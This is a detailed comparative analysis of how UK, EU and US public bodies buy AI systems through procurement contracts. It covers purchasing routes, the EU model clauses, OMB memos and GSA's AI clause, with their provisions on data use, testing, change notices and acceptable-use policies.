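# UK public-sector AI procurement compared with the EU model clauses and US federal acquisition rules

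## The three sets of rules and how far each one binds

Public procurement is how government bodies buy goods, services and building work from outside suppliers. The state gets much of its AI this way. A council that wants a chatbot for housing questions, or a hospital that wants software to read scans, will often license the system from a company. The contract then settles matters on which general law may give the buyer little help, such as whether the company may train its models on the buyer's data and how the buyer can end the arrangement.

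A purchase normally starts with a specification, the buyer's description of what it needs. Suppliers submit bids, called tenders, and the buyer scores them against criteria it announced beforehand and signs a contract with the winner. Some of the contract's terms usually come from a central purchasing body that has already agreed them with suppliers, and some from the buyer's own lawyers. For mass-market software, a good part comes from the supplier's licence. A government that wants protection in its AI contracts has to get its own terms into them, preferably in the document that takes priority, since contracts usually contain a rule on which document prevails when two conflict.

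A government can try to set terms for AI suppliers in four ways. It can publish guidance, which advises buyers but places no duty on suppliers, and a buyer who ignores it usually breaks no law. It can publish model clauses, which are ready-made contract text that binds a supplier only once a buyer puts it into a contract. It can instruct its agencies, whose officials must obey, but the supplier has no duty until an official turns the instruction into a contract term. Or it can prescribe a clause that purchasing officers must insert, so that every supplier who signs takes on the same duties, whether or not the officer thought to ask for them. The UK relies mainly on guidance and central agreements, the EU on model clauses, and the US on instructions and, since October 2026, a prescribed clause.

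### United Kingdom

The main central route for buying AI is a dynamic purchasing system (DPS), a list of approved suppliers that new suppliers can join at any time. Public bodies run small competitions among the suppliers on the list. The Government Commercial Agency (GCA), the UK's central purchasing body, runs the AI DPS (reference RM6200). The agency was called Crown Commercial Service (CCS) until 1 April 2026, and documents under the old name remain valid.

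According to GCA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the agency's page for buyers, a public body first registers, logs in and sets filters that describe what it needs. The system returns only the suppliers that match every filter, and the buyer exports their names and contact details to a spreadsheet. This shortlist is valid for two working days, after which the buyer has to search again because new suppliers may have joined. The buyer then runs a "further competition", in which it sends its detailed specification and evaluation criteria to the shortlisted suppliers and invites bids. It must invite them all, because leaving out eligible suppliers could breach procurement law. It then evaluates the bids and signs an order contract, which is between one public body and one supplier and can last up to four years.

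The protection has to be in the order contract. The AI DPS has core terms and a long set of schedules, including ones on security, testing and exit. GCA also offers intellectual property terms written for the AI market and a template for data ethics requirements. All of this binds the supplier once both sides have signed. But CCS promised its suppliers no exclusivity and no minimum volume of business, and departments can also buy AI outside the DPS, through general technology agreements such as G-Cloud, the government's catalogue of cloud services.

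The terms are also rather old. The AI DPS opened in September 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and most of its schedules are still at version 1.0. It was due to close on 23 February 2026, but Crown Commercial Service's *Extension of existing Dynamic Purchasing System for Artificial Intelligence DPS* (2025), a notice of 21 November, moved the end date to 23 February 2029 and raised the estimated value to £400 million. The agency said it needed time to design a replacement. An order contract signed in the DPS's last week could therefore run into 2033.

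That end date follows from the Procurement Act 2023, which now governs how public bodies in most of the UK run their competitions. The Act applies to procurements that began on or after 24 February 2025, and its transitional rules give a DPS from the earlier regime at most four more years. Purchases through the AI DPS stay under the older regulations until the DPS ends. The Act is binding, and a losing bidder can sue over a breach of its duties, but it regulates procedure (notices, competition, award) and does not prescribe what an AI supplier must promise.

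Buyers have to turn to guidance for that. The Office for AI, a government unit since absorbed into the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, led the work on *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) with the World Economic Forum and several government bodies. It addressed the guidelines to central government departments and added that other public bodies "may also follow" them. Their ten considerations include checking the data before going to market and avoiding systems that only the supplier can understand. The AI Playbook of February 2025 is also guidance, and covers how public bodies build and use AI as well as how they buy it. Neither text gives a buyer any right against a supplier.

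*PPN 017* (2025) is a procurement policy note, a government circular to its own buyers. It applies to all central departments, their executive agencies and other national public bodies at arm's length from ministers. Councils and the rest of the public sector "may wish to apply" it. The note requires very little of buyers and is milder than the American instructions. It permits suppliers to use AI when they write their bids and gives buyers three optional sample questions. Two ask whether the supplier used AI tools in its tender, and the third asks whether AI forms part of the product or service on offer. Buyers who use these questions should not score the answers, but a department may score AI questions of its own if it announces this in the tender documents.

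Councils are the worst served by this arrangement, because they buy AI that affects people directly while most of the central texts are written for other bodies. *Buying AI* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, reviewed the legislation, policy papers and guidance that a council might consult. It found that together they did not explain clearly or completely how to buy AI in the public interest. Terms such as fairness and public benefit lacked consistent definitions, and a council had to piece its duties together from scattered documents. The review shows that the British approach relies on the skill of individual buyers and that the texts meant to supply that skill are hard to use, though a review of documents cannot show how often councils sign poor contracts.

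### European Union

The EU model clauses (MCC-AI) are based on standard terms for buying algorithmic systems that Amsterdam began drafting in 2018. A group of procurement experts working with the European Commission later adapted those terms to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, while it was still a draft, and the first EU version appeared in 2023. After the Act became law in 2024, the drafters revised the clauses to fit the final text and published them in March 2025.

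The EU model clauses come in a full and a light version. The full version is for high-risk AI systems, which face the AI Act's strictest duties because they may harm health, safety or fundamental rights, and it follows the Act's requirements closely. The light version is shorter and covers all other AI systems. The buyer attaches either version as an annex to a main contract, which must still cover price, delivery, liability, governing law and much of the intellectual property.

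No public body in the EU has to use the clauses. They bind only those who sign them, and a supplier in a strong position can refuse. Once signed, though, they add to what the Act requires. The Act demands little for systems outside the high-risk category, so the light form creates duties that the Act does not. For high-risk systems, the full form partly repeats the Act, but it also makes the supplier owe the buyer duties that it already owes to regulators, and the buyer can enforce them under the contract.

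This matters more because the Act's start dates have been in flux. Under the original Act, most of the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting the duties start as late as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If a buyer attaches the full form today, the supplier's obligations under it start on the date in the contract, regardless of when the Act's duties apply. A buyer who wants those protections now would be unwise to rely on the Act for them.

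### United States

Federal agencies buy under a common set of acquisition regulations, and individual agencies add their own. Two offices matter for AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, instructs agencies through numbered memos. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates large standing contracts that other agencies order from, most importantly the Multiple Award Schedule, and writes their clauses.

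OMB's first memo on buying AI was M-24-18, which the Biden administration issued in September 2024. It applied to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 23 March 2025. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) rescinded and replaced it on 3 April 2025. M-24-18 therefore applied to new solicitations for only eleven days and covered hardly any contracts, so comparisons that still treat it as the US rule are out of date.

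The replacement, M-25-22, covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memo's date, and options exercised after that day to renew or extend older contracts. Agencies had 270 days to bring their internal purchasing procedures into line. Among other things, they must bring together a team from several disciplines for an AI purchase and decide early whether the system is likely to serve as high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, services or safety. Vought mixed requirements ("must") with recommendations ("should") throughout the memo, so an agency can depart from a fair part of it without disobeying.

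The memo has wide exclusions. It does not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI that forms part of a national security system. It also excludes AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work, and AI bought for basic or experimental research, unless the research aims at a particular application within the agency. More awkwardly, it excludes any "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded".

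M-25-22 binds agencies and leaves them to write the contract terms. GSA drafted terms itself in clause 552.239-7001. It attached the draft to a planned update of the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 March 2026, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), required contracting officers to insert the clause in all solicitations and contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a phrase that GSA did not define. When an agency placed an order, however, it and the supplier could jointly revise the paragraphs on intellectual property, privacy, portability and changes to the model.

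Industry objected, and on 17 June GSA published a narrower text for comment, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The new version covered only large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and only where they process government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that GSA also exempted LLMs embedded in common commercial products and those "incidental" to the main purchase, a term it did not define. But GSA extended the clause down the supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026) points out that the duties would reach developers and operators who may never have signed the main contract.

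More than 75 comments followed, and Palantir, the data analytics company, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. GSA did not wait for formal rulemaking. According to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm blog, it announced the final text on 28 September 2026 as a class deviation, which is an agency's authorised departure from its own purchasing regulations. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use the clause at once and could add it to existing contracts at their discretion. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). GSA also planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule in an update scheduled for 6 November.

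GSA's AI clause binds suppliers more directly than any other instrument covered here. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it overrides conflicting supplier terms, including click-through terms, and prime contractors must pass it on to certain subcontractors whose work involves an LLM processing government data. The clause does not automatically apply to a department that buys entirely outside GSA's contracts, and it does not cover a contractor's purely internal use of AI. It also may not last, just as M-24-18 did not. The clause is a deviation, which is quick to make and presumably about as quick to undo. It stands until GSA rescinds it or puts it through formal rulemaking, for which GSA has given no date.

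### A hard case: the office suite with an AI assistant

Suppose a public body renews its licence for an ordinary office suite, and the new version includes an AI assistant that drafts and summarises text. Which of these rules apply if the body did not set out to buy AI?

Under M-25-22, the American buyer must check whether the product is widely available to the public, rather than specialised or customised for the agency, and whether the AI is part of a product with substantial non-AI purposes. An ordinary office suite meets both criteria and falls outside the memo. Vought gives the example of a word processor with AI that suggests text or corrects spelling. He contrasts it with word processing software that people use mainly for its AI, which the memo likely covers. An assistant sold as a separate licence on top of the suite looks closer to the second example, though the memo does not settle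 the point.

GSA's June draft had much the same exemption, including the examples of a word processor and a map navigation system. The final clause instead expressly covers document and productivity tools with LLM functions, provided that the LLM is a material feature and that government data goes into it or comes out of it. An agency that orders the suite through GSA can therefore be exempt from OMB's instructions on buying AI but subject to GSA's clause for the same product. There is some logic in this, because OMB's exemption depends on the kind of product, whereas GSA's clause depends on what happens to the data. A confidential draft pasted into an assistant is equally exposed whether the agency bought the assistant separately or got it free with a spreadsheet program.

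In the UK, no special term enters the contract automatically. *Guidelines for AI procurement* anticipates AI inside other products and advises buyers to consult their organisation's technical architect and use "commercial judgement" about the contract. *PPN 017* gives a similar example, a video-conferencing suite that can also transcribe meetings, and suggests that departments will probably want a term forbidding the supplier to train on the recordings without written consent. This advice is sensible, but it depends on the buyer noticing the transcription feature, asking about it and getting the term into the contract.

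For an EU buyer, the right form of the model clauses depends on how staff use the assistant. Staff who draft letters with it are not operating a high-risk system, so the light form would be the natural annex, if the supplier accepts it. If the personnel department starts using the same assistant to rank job applicants, that use falls within a field the AI Act lists as high-risk, and the full form becomes the right one even though the licence has not changed.

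Something similar can happen under the GSA clause, which Wiley calls "self-deleting" because it does not apply where the government neither requires nor uses the LLM functions. If an agency buys the suite with the assistant switched off, the clause does not apply, presumably until an administrator switches the assistant on and staff start using it.

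## What suppliers must promise about risk, data and use

A contractual safeguard is a duty that the supplier owes the buyer, who can enforce it by withholding payment, claiming damages or ending the contract. A regulator enforces duties in general law, whether or not the buyer acts, and nobody enforces advice to the buyer. All three can address the same concern. For example, data protection law restricts what a supplier may do with residents' personal data, and *PPN 017* suggests that departments ask suppliers not to train AI on recordings of their meetings. A signed term against training gives the department a claim if the supplier does it anyway. For material that is confidential but not personal, such as a draft budget, the signed term may be the only real protection.

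### Risk, records and explanations

The full form of the EU model clauses has the most complete list of duties about how a system works. Before delivery, the supplier must set up a risk management system. The supplier must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and keep the analysis current while the contract runs. It must use relevant and representative data and check that data for bias. It must also provide technical documentation and instructions for use, and the system must log events automatically so that the buyer can later trace what happened. Staff who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must suit its purpose.

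If the supplier has reason to think that the system falls short of the clauses, it must correct the fault at once and inform the buyer. It must also help the buyer explain individual decisions. Suppose a family asks why a system ranked it low for social housing. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions from the body that uses the system, but that body may not know how the software weighed the facts. The clauses require the supplier to say which factors led to the result and what change in the input would have altered it. Without such a term, a council would struggle to get that information from an unwilling supplier.

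The light version drops the duties tied to regulatory approval of high-risk systems, such as the quality management system and the formal conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* describes this version as "customisable to specific needs". A council can therefore leave out heavy logging for a translation tool, but the same flexibility lets a supplier press for further cuts.

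Albert Sanchez-Graells, a procurement law scholar at the University of Bristol, has criticised the 2025 update for changing little and leaving the clauses hard to put into practice. The first criticism is a little harsh, since the drafters revised the clauses mainly to match the final AI Act. The second is more serious, because a duty to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy is enforceable only if the contract specifies the level, how to measure it and on which data. The clauses leave those details to annexes that the parties fill in. The official commentary on applying and customising the clauses can explain what belongs in an annex, but it cannot set the number of missed tumours that a hospital should accept. A buyer without technical staff may well copy the supplier's advertised figures into the annex, which would hold the supplier only to the performance it already claims.

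British buyers start with fewer ready-made terms. The data ethics template for the AI DPS binds a supplier only after a buyer has completed it and put it into the order contract. The AI Playbook calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages" of a system's use, but leaves each buyer to draft the terms that would make a supplier support it. Buyers must also draft their own terms on explanations, bias checks and error rates.

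In the US, M-25-22 requires agencies to write contracts that ensure compliance with the minimum risk practices for high-impact AI. Those practices come from the companion memo M-25-21 and include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. The agency is responsible for them, but the contract must require the supplier to help. Vought gives the example of requiring the vendor to provide enough descriptive information for the impact assessment to be completed. When practicable, agencies must also disclose in the solicitation that a high-impact use is planned or reasonably likely, so that bidders can price the work.

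GSA's March draft was more concrete. If a system used intermediate steps such as reasoning or retrieval, it had to summarise them, explain why it routed a question to one model rather than another, and link to its sources. The EU text covers more kinds of risk, but a purchasing officer could check GSA's requirement quickly.

### Government data

M-25-22 also requires agencies to ensure that their contracts permanently prohibit suppliers from using non-public agency data, and the resulting outputs, to further train publicly or commercially available AI without explicit agency consent. Because the ban covers outputs, a supplier cannot avoid it by training on the model's summaries of agency documents instead of the documents themselves. The ban does not cover a model built for the agency alone, which is sensible because an agency may well want its own model to learn from its files. Suppliers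 may collect and keep agency data only where the contract's purposes reasonably require it. Where personal information is involved, agencies must also include privacy terms and consult their senior privacy officials before they issue the solicitation.

GSA's March draft had a wider ban. Suppliers could not use government data to improve any AI model for other customers or for commercial purposes, or to inform advertising, sales or other business decisions. They had to log, justify and minimise human access to the data. At the end of the contract, they had to delete the data and certify in writing that they had done so.

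Metadata is a harder problem because it can reveal something even when no document leaks. A supplier might delete every prompt but keep a record that one office ran thousands of queries about a single port in one week. GSA's final clause addresses this with the term "government usage context", meaning information that exists because the government used the model and that shows how the government works or supports a material inference about its non-public activities. Records can qualify together even if none would alone. Will reports that the definition resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, proposed at GSA's listening session in July. Companies that host, support or secure the system may access government data only as far as the contract requires.

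The EU model clauses are simpler. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the supplier may use the buyer's data sets only to perform the contract. The British terms predate the problem of suppliers training commercial models on buyers' data. Suppliers under the AI DPS must process personal data as the contract's data schedule prescribes, keep government data on secure systems and tell the buyer at once if they suspect loss or corruption. A buyer could argue that training a commercial model on its documents exceeds the supplier's permission to use them, but it would have to rely on general wording because the terms lack an express ban, which would take only one sentence to add.

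### Accuracy and "unbiased AI"

American suppliers also face a duty with no real counterpart in the UK or the EU. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, and OMB issued instructions for carrying it out that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memo M-26-04; Vought, 2025) sets out two principles for language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should be a nonpartisan tool, and developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

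Every solicitation or order for a language model after 11 December 2025 must include contract terms on these principles. Agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they exercise an option to extend. They must request at least four things from the vendor:

- the acceptable-use policy, in which the developer sets out which uses it permits;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores;
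- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a channel through which users can report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more information can ask about system prompts, content filters, bias test results, or changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator. It should avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. It should also make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that it can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

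M-26-04 has no exemption for common commercial products, and agencies must also request information about language models inside other software. An agency renewing the licence for an office suite whose assistant runs on a language model must therefore ask about political neutrality, even if the suite is exempt from M-25-22, OMB's general rules on buying AI.

GSA wrote both principles into its March draft, with diversity, equity and inclusion as the example of an ideological dogma. It removed the example in June and most of the rest in September. The final clause requires "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users seek factual information. It also says the supplier "must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Read literally, this puts the duty on the company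 rather than the model, which GSA presumably did not intend. Resellers will also struggle with the clause's wording, because they don't design or train models.

Tillipman welcomed the removal with a "Hallelujah" and said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually". Civil-liberties groups were relieved but had more reservations, because the government can still ask for documents tied to the principles and assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that she supported testing for bias but did not know what that phrase meant, and worried that officials could use it to reject companies over content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the duty of objectivity still left officials some room to "force the hand of a vendor", though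 less than before.

Their worry seems well founded. A supplier can dispute a finding that its model gives wrong dates, because there is a right date. It has much less basis for disputing an official's finding that the model is ideological if the contract does not define "ideological".

### Subcontractors and foreign control

Most companies that sell AI to government did not build the model. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a firm with 200 employees that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The March draft made the firm responsible for its AI provider's compliance with the whole clause, even though it used the provider's model under a click-through agreement it could not negotiate.

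In June GSA tried to solve this with four supply-chain roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider), each with its own companion clause. The prime contractor had to determine each vendor's role. Industry disliked this too. The PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who publish a model's parameters for anyone to download and may not know who uses them. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

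GSA largely accepted Nvidia's point. The final clause drops the four roles and covers subcontractors only if they handle government data. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists the relevant work as designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring a language model that processes such data. The prime contractor must use best efforts to vet these subcontractors and must be able to show compliance, for example through their written attestations. It must also notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. In the March draft, the 72-hour limit applied to confirmed or suspected security incidents. A material violation can also be an act that intrusion detection would not catch, such as training on government data without permission.

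GSA similarly relaxed its rules on foreign control. The March draft allowed only "American AI Systems" and prohibited any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Taken literally, that would exclude much ordinary open-source software. By June, as Crowell & Moring explain, suppliers had only to "maximize" their use of models from US-incorporated companies free of foreign control, and could use incidental foreign components that posed no security risk. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). BSA, the software industry's trade association, asked GSA to remove the foreign-based restrictions on open-source components.

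The final text is a partial concession to them. Prime contractors need not pass the foreign-control terms down for open-source components or for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data. The exception does not cover open-weight models. There is a case for this distinction, because outsiders can inspect a fully open model for hidden behaviour far more thoroughly than one with only its weights published. But few developers publish their training data, so most models that people call open do not qualify.

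GSA did not grant all of suppliers' other requests. BSA had asked for a wider exception for commercial products, but GSA expressly included productivity tools in the clause. PSC had asked for a phased timeline, but the clause became mandatory three weeks after its release. GSA did cap a supplier's liability for decommissioning costs after termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. But it also widened the government's power to suspend use. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the supplier had fixed its performance, while the final clause lets it suspend use at any time.

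### When the supplier's policy forbids the use

AI developers usually publish an acceptable-use policy that forbids some uses outright. A government may lawfully want to do one of those things, which raises the question of whose terms prevail.

GSA wrote its first draft during a dispute over this question between Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Department of Defense. The department had reportedly demanded permission to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that all federal agencies were then ordered to stop using the company's technology. The federal appeals court in Washington later backed the department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling could make contractors more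 careful about discussing such disputes publicly. But Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that federal agencies can now buy Claude through GSA at 40% off usage charges.

The March draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract, and the clause would override any conflicting policy or commercial agreement. The system also "must not refuse" a task because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The law firm WSGR concluded that a supplier's own limits on lawful government use would probably have no effect.

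Ward & Berry objected in *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* that GSA had not defined discretionary policies, and that developers build safety mechanisms into a model during training, which makes them hard to separate out. GSA had partly anticipated the second objection, because the draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights. A supplier might have had to switch off a removable filter, but would not have had to remove a refusal that the model had learned. Suppliers could also negotiate, because the licence and the ban on refusals were both in the intellectual property paragraph, which could be revised in each order.

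In June GSA limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in the contract, and to commercially available features needed to fulfil it. Suppose a benefits agency orders a model to summarise case files and later wants it to rank claimants for fraud investigation, which the developer's policy forbids. Under the March text the agency could insist on the ranking as long as it was lawful. Under the June text the agency has no licence for the ranking, so the policy doesn't remove any right it had. If the agency had included fraud ranking in its original order, the supplier would have agreed to provide it and could hardly invoke a general policy later. The supplier might still argue that a function it blocks for every customer is not a commercially available feature.

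The final clause still overrides conflicting supplier terms, but how much conflict there is depends on what the government has a right to do. If GSA kept the June licence, which seems likely after a summer of narrowing the text, the description of work in each order will decide most disputes. M-26-04 requires agencies to request the acceptable-use policy in the solicitation. This helps, perhaps by accident, because an official who reads the policy will know about any forbidden use before signing.

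British contracts achieve a similar result more simply. GCA's standard order form excludes supplier terms that are not part of the agreed contract, including any that come with the delivery. Under G-Cloud, the supplier's terms are part of the contract but rank below the government's, so a supplier's ban on a particular use applies unless a higher-ranking term contradicts it. In both cases, the buyer is safest if the order describes the intended use.

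The EU model clauses do not settle which terms prevail, because they are an annex and the main contract determines how its parts rank. However, the AI Act gives the supplier's limits on use some legal weight that they lack in the UK and US. Once the high-risk duties apply, a public body must use a high-risk system in line with the supplier's instructions. If it repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use that the supplier did not intend, it takes on a provider's legal duties, including the risk management and documentation that it would otherwise have bought.

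## The buyer's right to test, inspect and monitor

A public body can check an AI system before it signs the contract, when the supplier delivers, and while staff use it. Before award, it can run competing products on sample work to see which does best. At acceptance, it tests the delivered system against criteria in the contract and can withhold approval, and usually payment, if the system fails. In an audit, it inspects the supplier's records, such as event logs, data documentation and test results. Monitoring means measuring the live system on the buyer's real work throughout the contract.

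Buyers of conventional software can rely largely on acceptance testing, because a payroll program that calculates correctly in March will calculate the same way in June unless somebody installs an update. A language model supplied as an online service can change without the buyer's staff seeing any difference in the chat window. The developer can swap the model, rewrite the hidden instructions that steer it or tighten a content filter. The work can change too, for example when a new benefit brings in forms that the model misreads. After either kind of change, earlier test results are out of date. An audit may reveal the problem months later, but monitoring can catch it while the office can still correct the affected decisions.

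### OMB's instructions to US agencies

On testing, Vought gives agencies detailed rules of varying force in M-25-22.

| What the agency does | Force |
|---|---|
| Seek demonstrations and tests in conditions close to real use | Should, where practicable |
| Test proposed solutions when evaluating bids | Must, to the greatest extent practicable |
| Consider a test environment on its own networks | Should |
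| Secure the ability to monitor and evaluate the system regularly | Must |
| Use data it has defined itself in independent evaluations | Must |
| Keep that data from the vendor and make it resemble live data | Should |
| Obtain the access and time it needs for independent evaluation | Must, unless it lets the vendor run the tests |
| Set out the vendor's testing procedures in the contract | Must |
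| Require the vendor to monitor performance and correct unacceptable behaviour | Encouraged |
| Require new versions to meet performance standards, or a return to the old version | Encouraged |
| Require notice before the vendor adds new AI features | Should consider, where relevant |
| Evaluate the system's value periodically | Should, to the extent practicable |

The rule on test data exists because a vendor that has seen the questions can tune its system to answer them. The agency must therefore use its own data, yet oddly, keeping that data secret is only recommended. When the agency tests a hosted model, it also sends the questions to the vendor's servers. Testing on government-owned systems avoids this if the vendor is willing to install its model there. Otherwise, the agency needs new test cases from time to time.

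Some agencies will lack the staff to test. The memo lets them leave the work to the vendor "when most appropriate", a condition it does not explain. They must then monitor the testing closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. A score of 94% alone would not meet that standard, because the agency would also need the test cases, the model's answers and the scoring rules. The contract must not prevent the agency from disclosing the vendor's methods or results internally, so that an office that finds a fault can warn colleagues.

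Vought strongly encourages agencies to buy by results. The contract states the performance the agency wants, and a surveillance plan sets out how the agency will measure it. Agencies that tie payment to these measures must consider carefully whether the measures match the outcome they need. For example, a benefits office that rewards short summaries may get summaries that leave out the medical evidence.

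Vought's memo is weaker on system updates. It suggests quarterly or biannual reviews, which could leave a faulty update in use for months. Between reviews, the agency depends on the vendor's warnings, but the memo only suggests that agencies consider requiring notice of new features. For a system that affects people's income, advance notice and a right to return to the old version ought to be standard terms.

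### Benchmarks and change notices under the GSA clause

GSA's clause deals with change more directly. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that the government can run its own automated benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users. The supplier must make best efforts to provide the necessary tools and interfaces. A developer's published scores usually describe the model alone, whereas staff use a version with added instructions, filters and document search, any of which can introduce errors.

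The government may test for a broad range of subjects, quoted by Will as "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". An agency could therefore test whether summaries omit appeal deadlines without first negotiating the right. But the list also includes the undefined phrase about ideology that worried McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. This vagueness is more troubling in a right to test than in a promise about design, because the same government can write the test, set the pass mark and suspend the model.

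Pullin and colleagues note that, under the June draft, agencies could run benchmarks unannounced and had to disclose them only when they used the results to justify action against the supplier. Agencies have good reason to keep the test questions secret but less reason to withhold a failure, since they can tell a supplier that its model confuses two kinds of disability payment without revealing the questions.

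The clause also requires the supplier to give the agency a summary of the system's intermediate actions, its choices between models, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. The requirement covers only functions that the system performs and records. The agency gets the summary through a documented programming interface, which includes an audit trail for administrators. If the capability does not exist when the agency awards the contract, the supplier may develop it on a best-efforts basis and offer an interim method. GSA sensibly added that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so an auditor can learn which documents the system retrieved but not why the model did not use one of them.

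The supplier must notify the government of a harmful change within seven calendar days. The duty covers a material change that materially increases biased output, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades performance or truthfulness. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and what negative effects it found. As Zava points out, the seven days start when the supplier identifies the change, so the notice is not an advance warning. Staff may already have used the worse version for weeks, and a supplier that does little testing will identify few harmful changes.

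GSA's June draft required 30 days' advance notice of planned material changes, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Neither Zava nor Will mentions this requirement when describing the final clause, which suggests that GSA dropped it.

The agency has a different right when the supplier discontinues or replaces a model. Before doing so, the supplier must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor and its documentation while the old model still runs. The overlap is at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. An order should say which versions count as major or minor, because developers choose their own version numbers. The agency has no guarantee of an overlap, because a supplier that makes reasonable efforts but cannot keep both models running has probably not breached the clause.

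The agency gets less protection when a third party controls the retirement, as is often the case when the supplier did not build the model. The supplier then has five business days to pass on the third party's notice, and must make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. The 30-day and 15-day minimums do not help much if the developer has already fixed the date. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November. A reseller that used all five business days would have told its customer on 7 October, leaving 54 days. That is comfortable, but it depends on how much notice the developer chooses to give rather than on the clause.

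### What suppliers objected to

Suppliers' main complaint was about control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell commercial products and services to the government, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that integrators cannot answer for models they do not control. An integrator, which connects a developer's model to the agency's systems, can test the result but cannot undo the developer's changes to the model. BSA similarly asked GSA to recognise that developers and government customers share responsibility for how a model behaves.

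GSA partly addressed this objection. In the third-party rule, it accepts that a reseller cannot postpone a model's retirement. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the prime contractor must provide guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how the model is configured and deployed. A reseller can do this, but it leaves the agency with more of the work. PilieroMazza, a law firm, had already called June's 30-day and 15-day overlap "far less burdensome than the prior version".

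The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) wanted GSA to judge by risk whether a change is material, and to give suppliers time to cure a fault before termination. The request about materiality is reasonable, because developers adjust their systems constantly and an agency notified of every adjustment would soon stop reading the notices. But the supplier cannot judge the risk alone, because a change that is trivial for someone drafting emails may matter a lot to someone summarising disability claims. The agency should therefore list in its order the changes that matter to it. A cure period before termination is fair, provided the agency can stop using the model in the meantime, as GSA's suspension right allows.

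### Audits under the EU model clauses

The EU model clauses rely more on audit. The buyer, or someone acting for it, may check whether the supplier complies with them, and the supplier must cooperate. An auditor would begin with the technical documentation, risk analysis and event logs that the full version of the clauses requires. If the documents describe a bias check on data about older applicants, for example, the auditor can ask for the data and the results.

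For high-risk AI systems, the EU AI Act requires the provider and the public body to each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different. A dispute over a benefit can easily last longer than that, so a benefits office may need to set a longer period, within the limits of data protection law.

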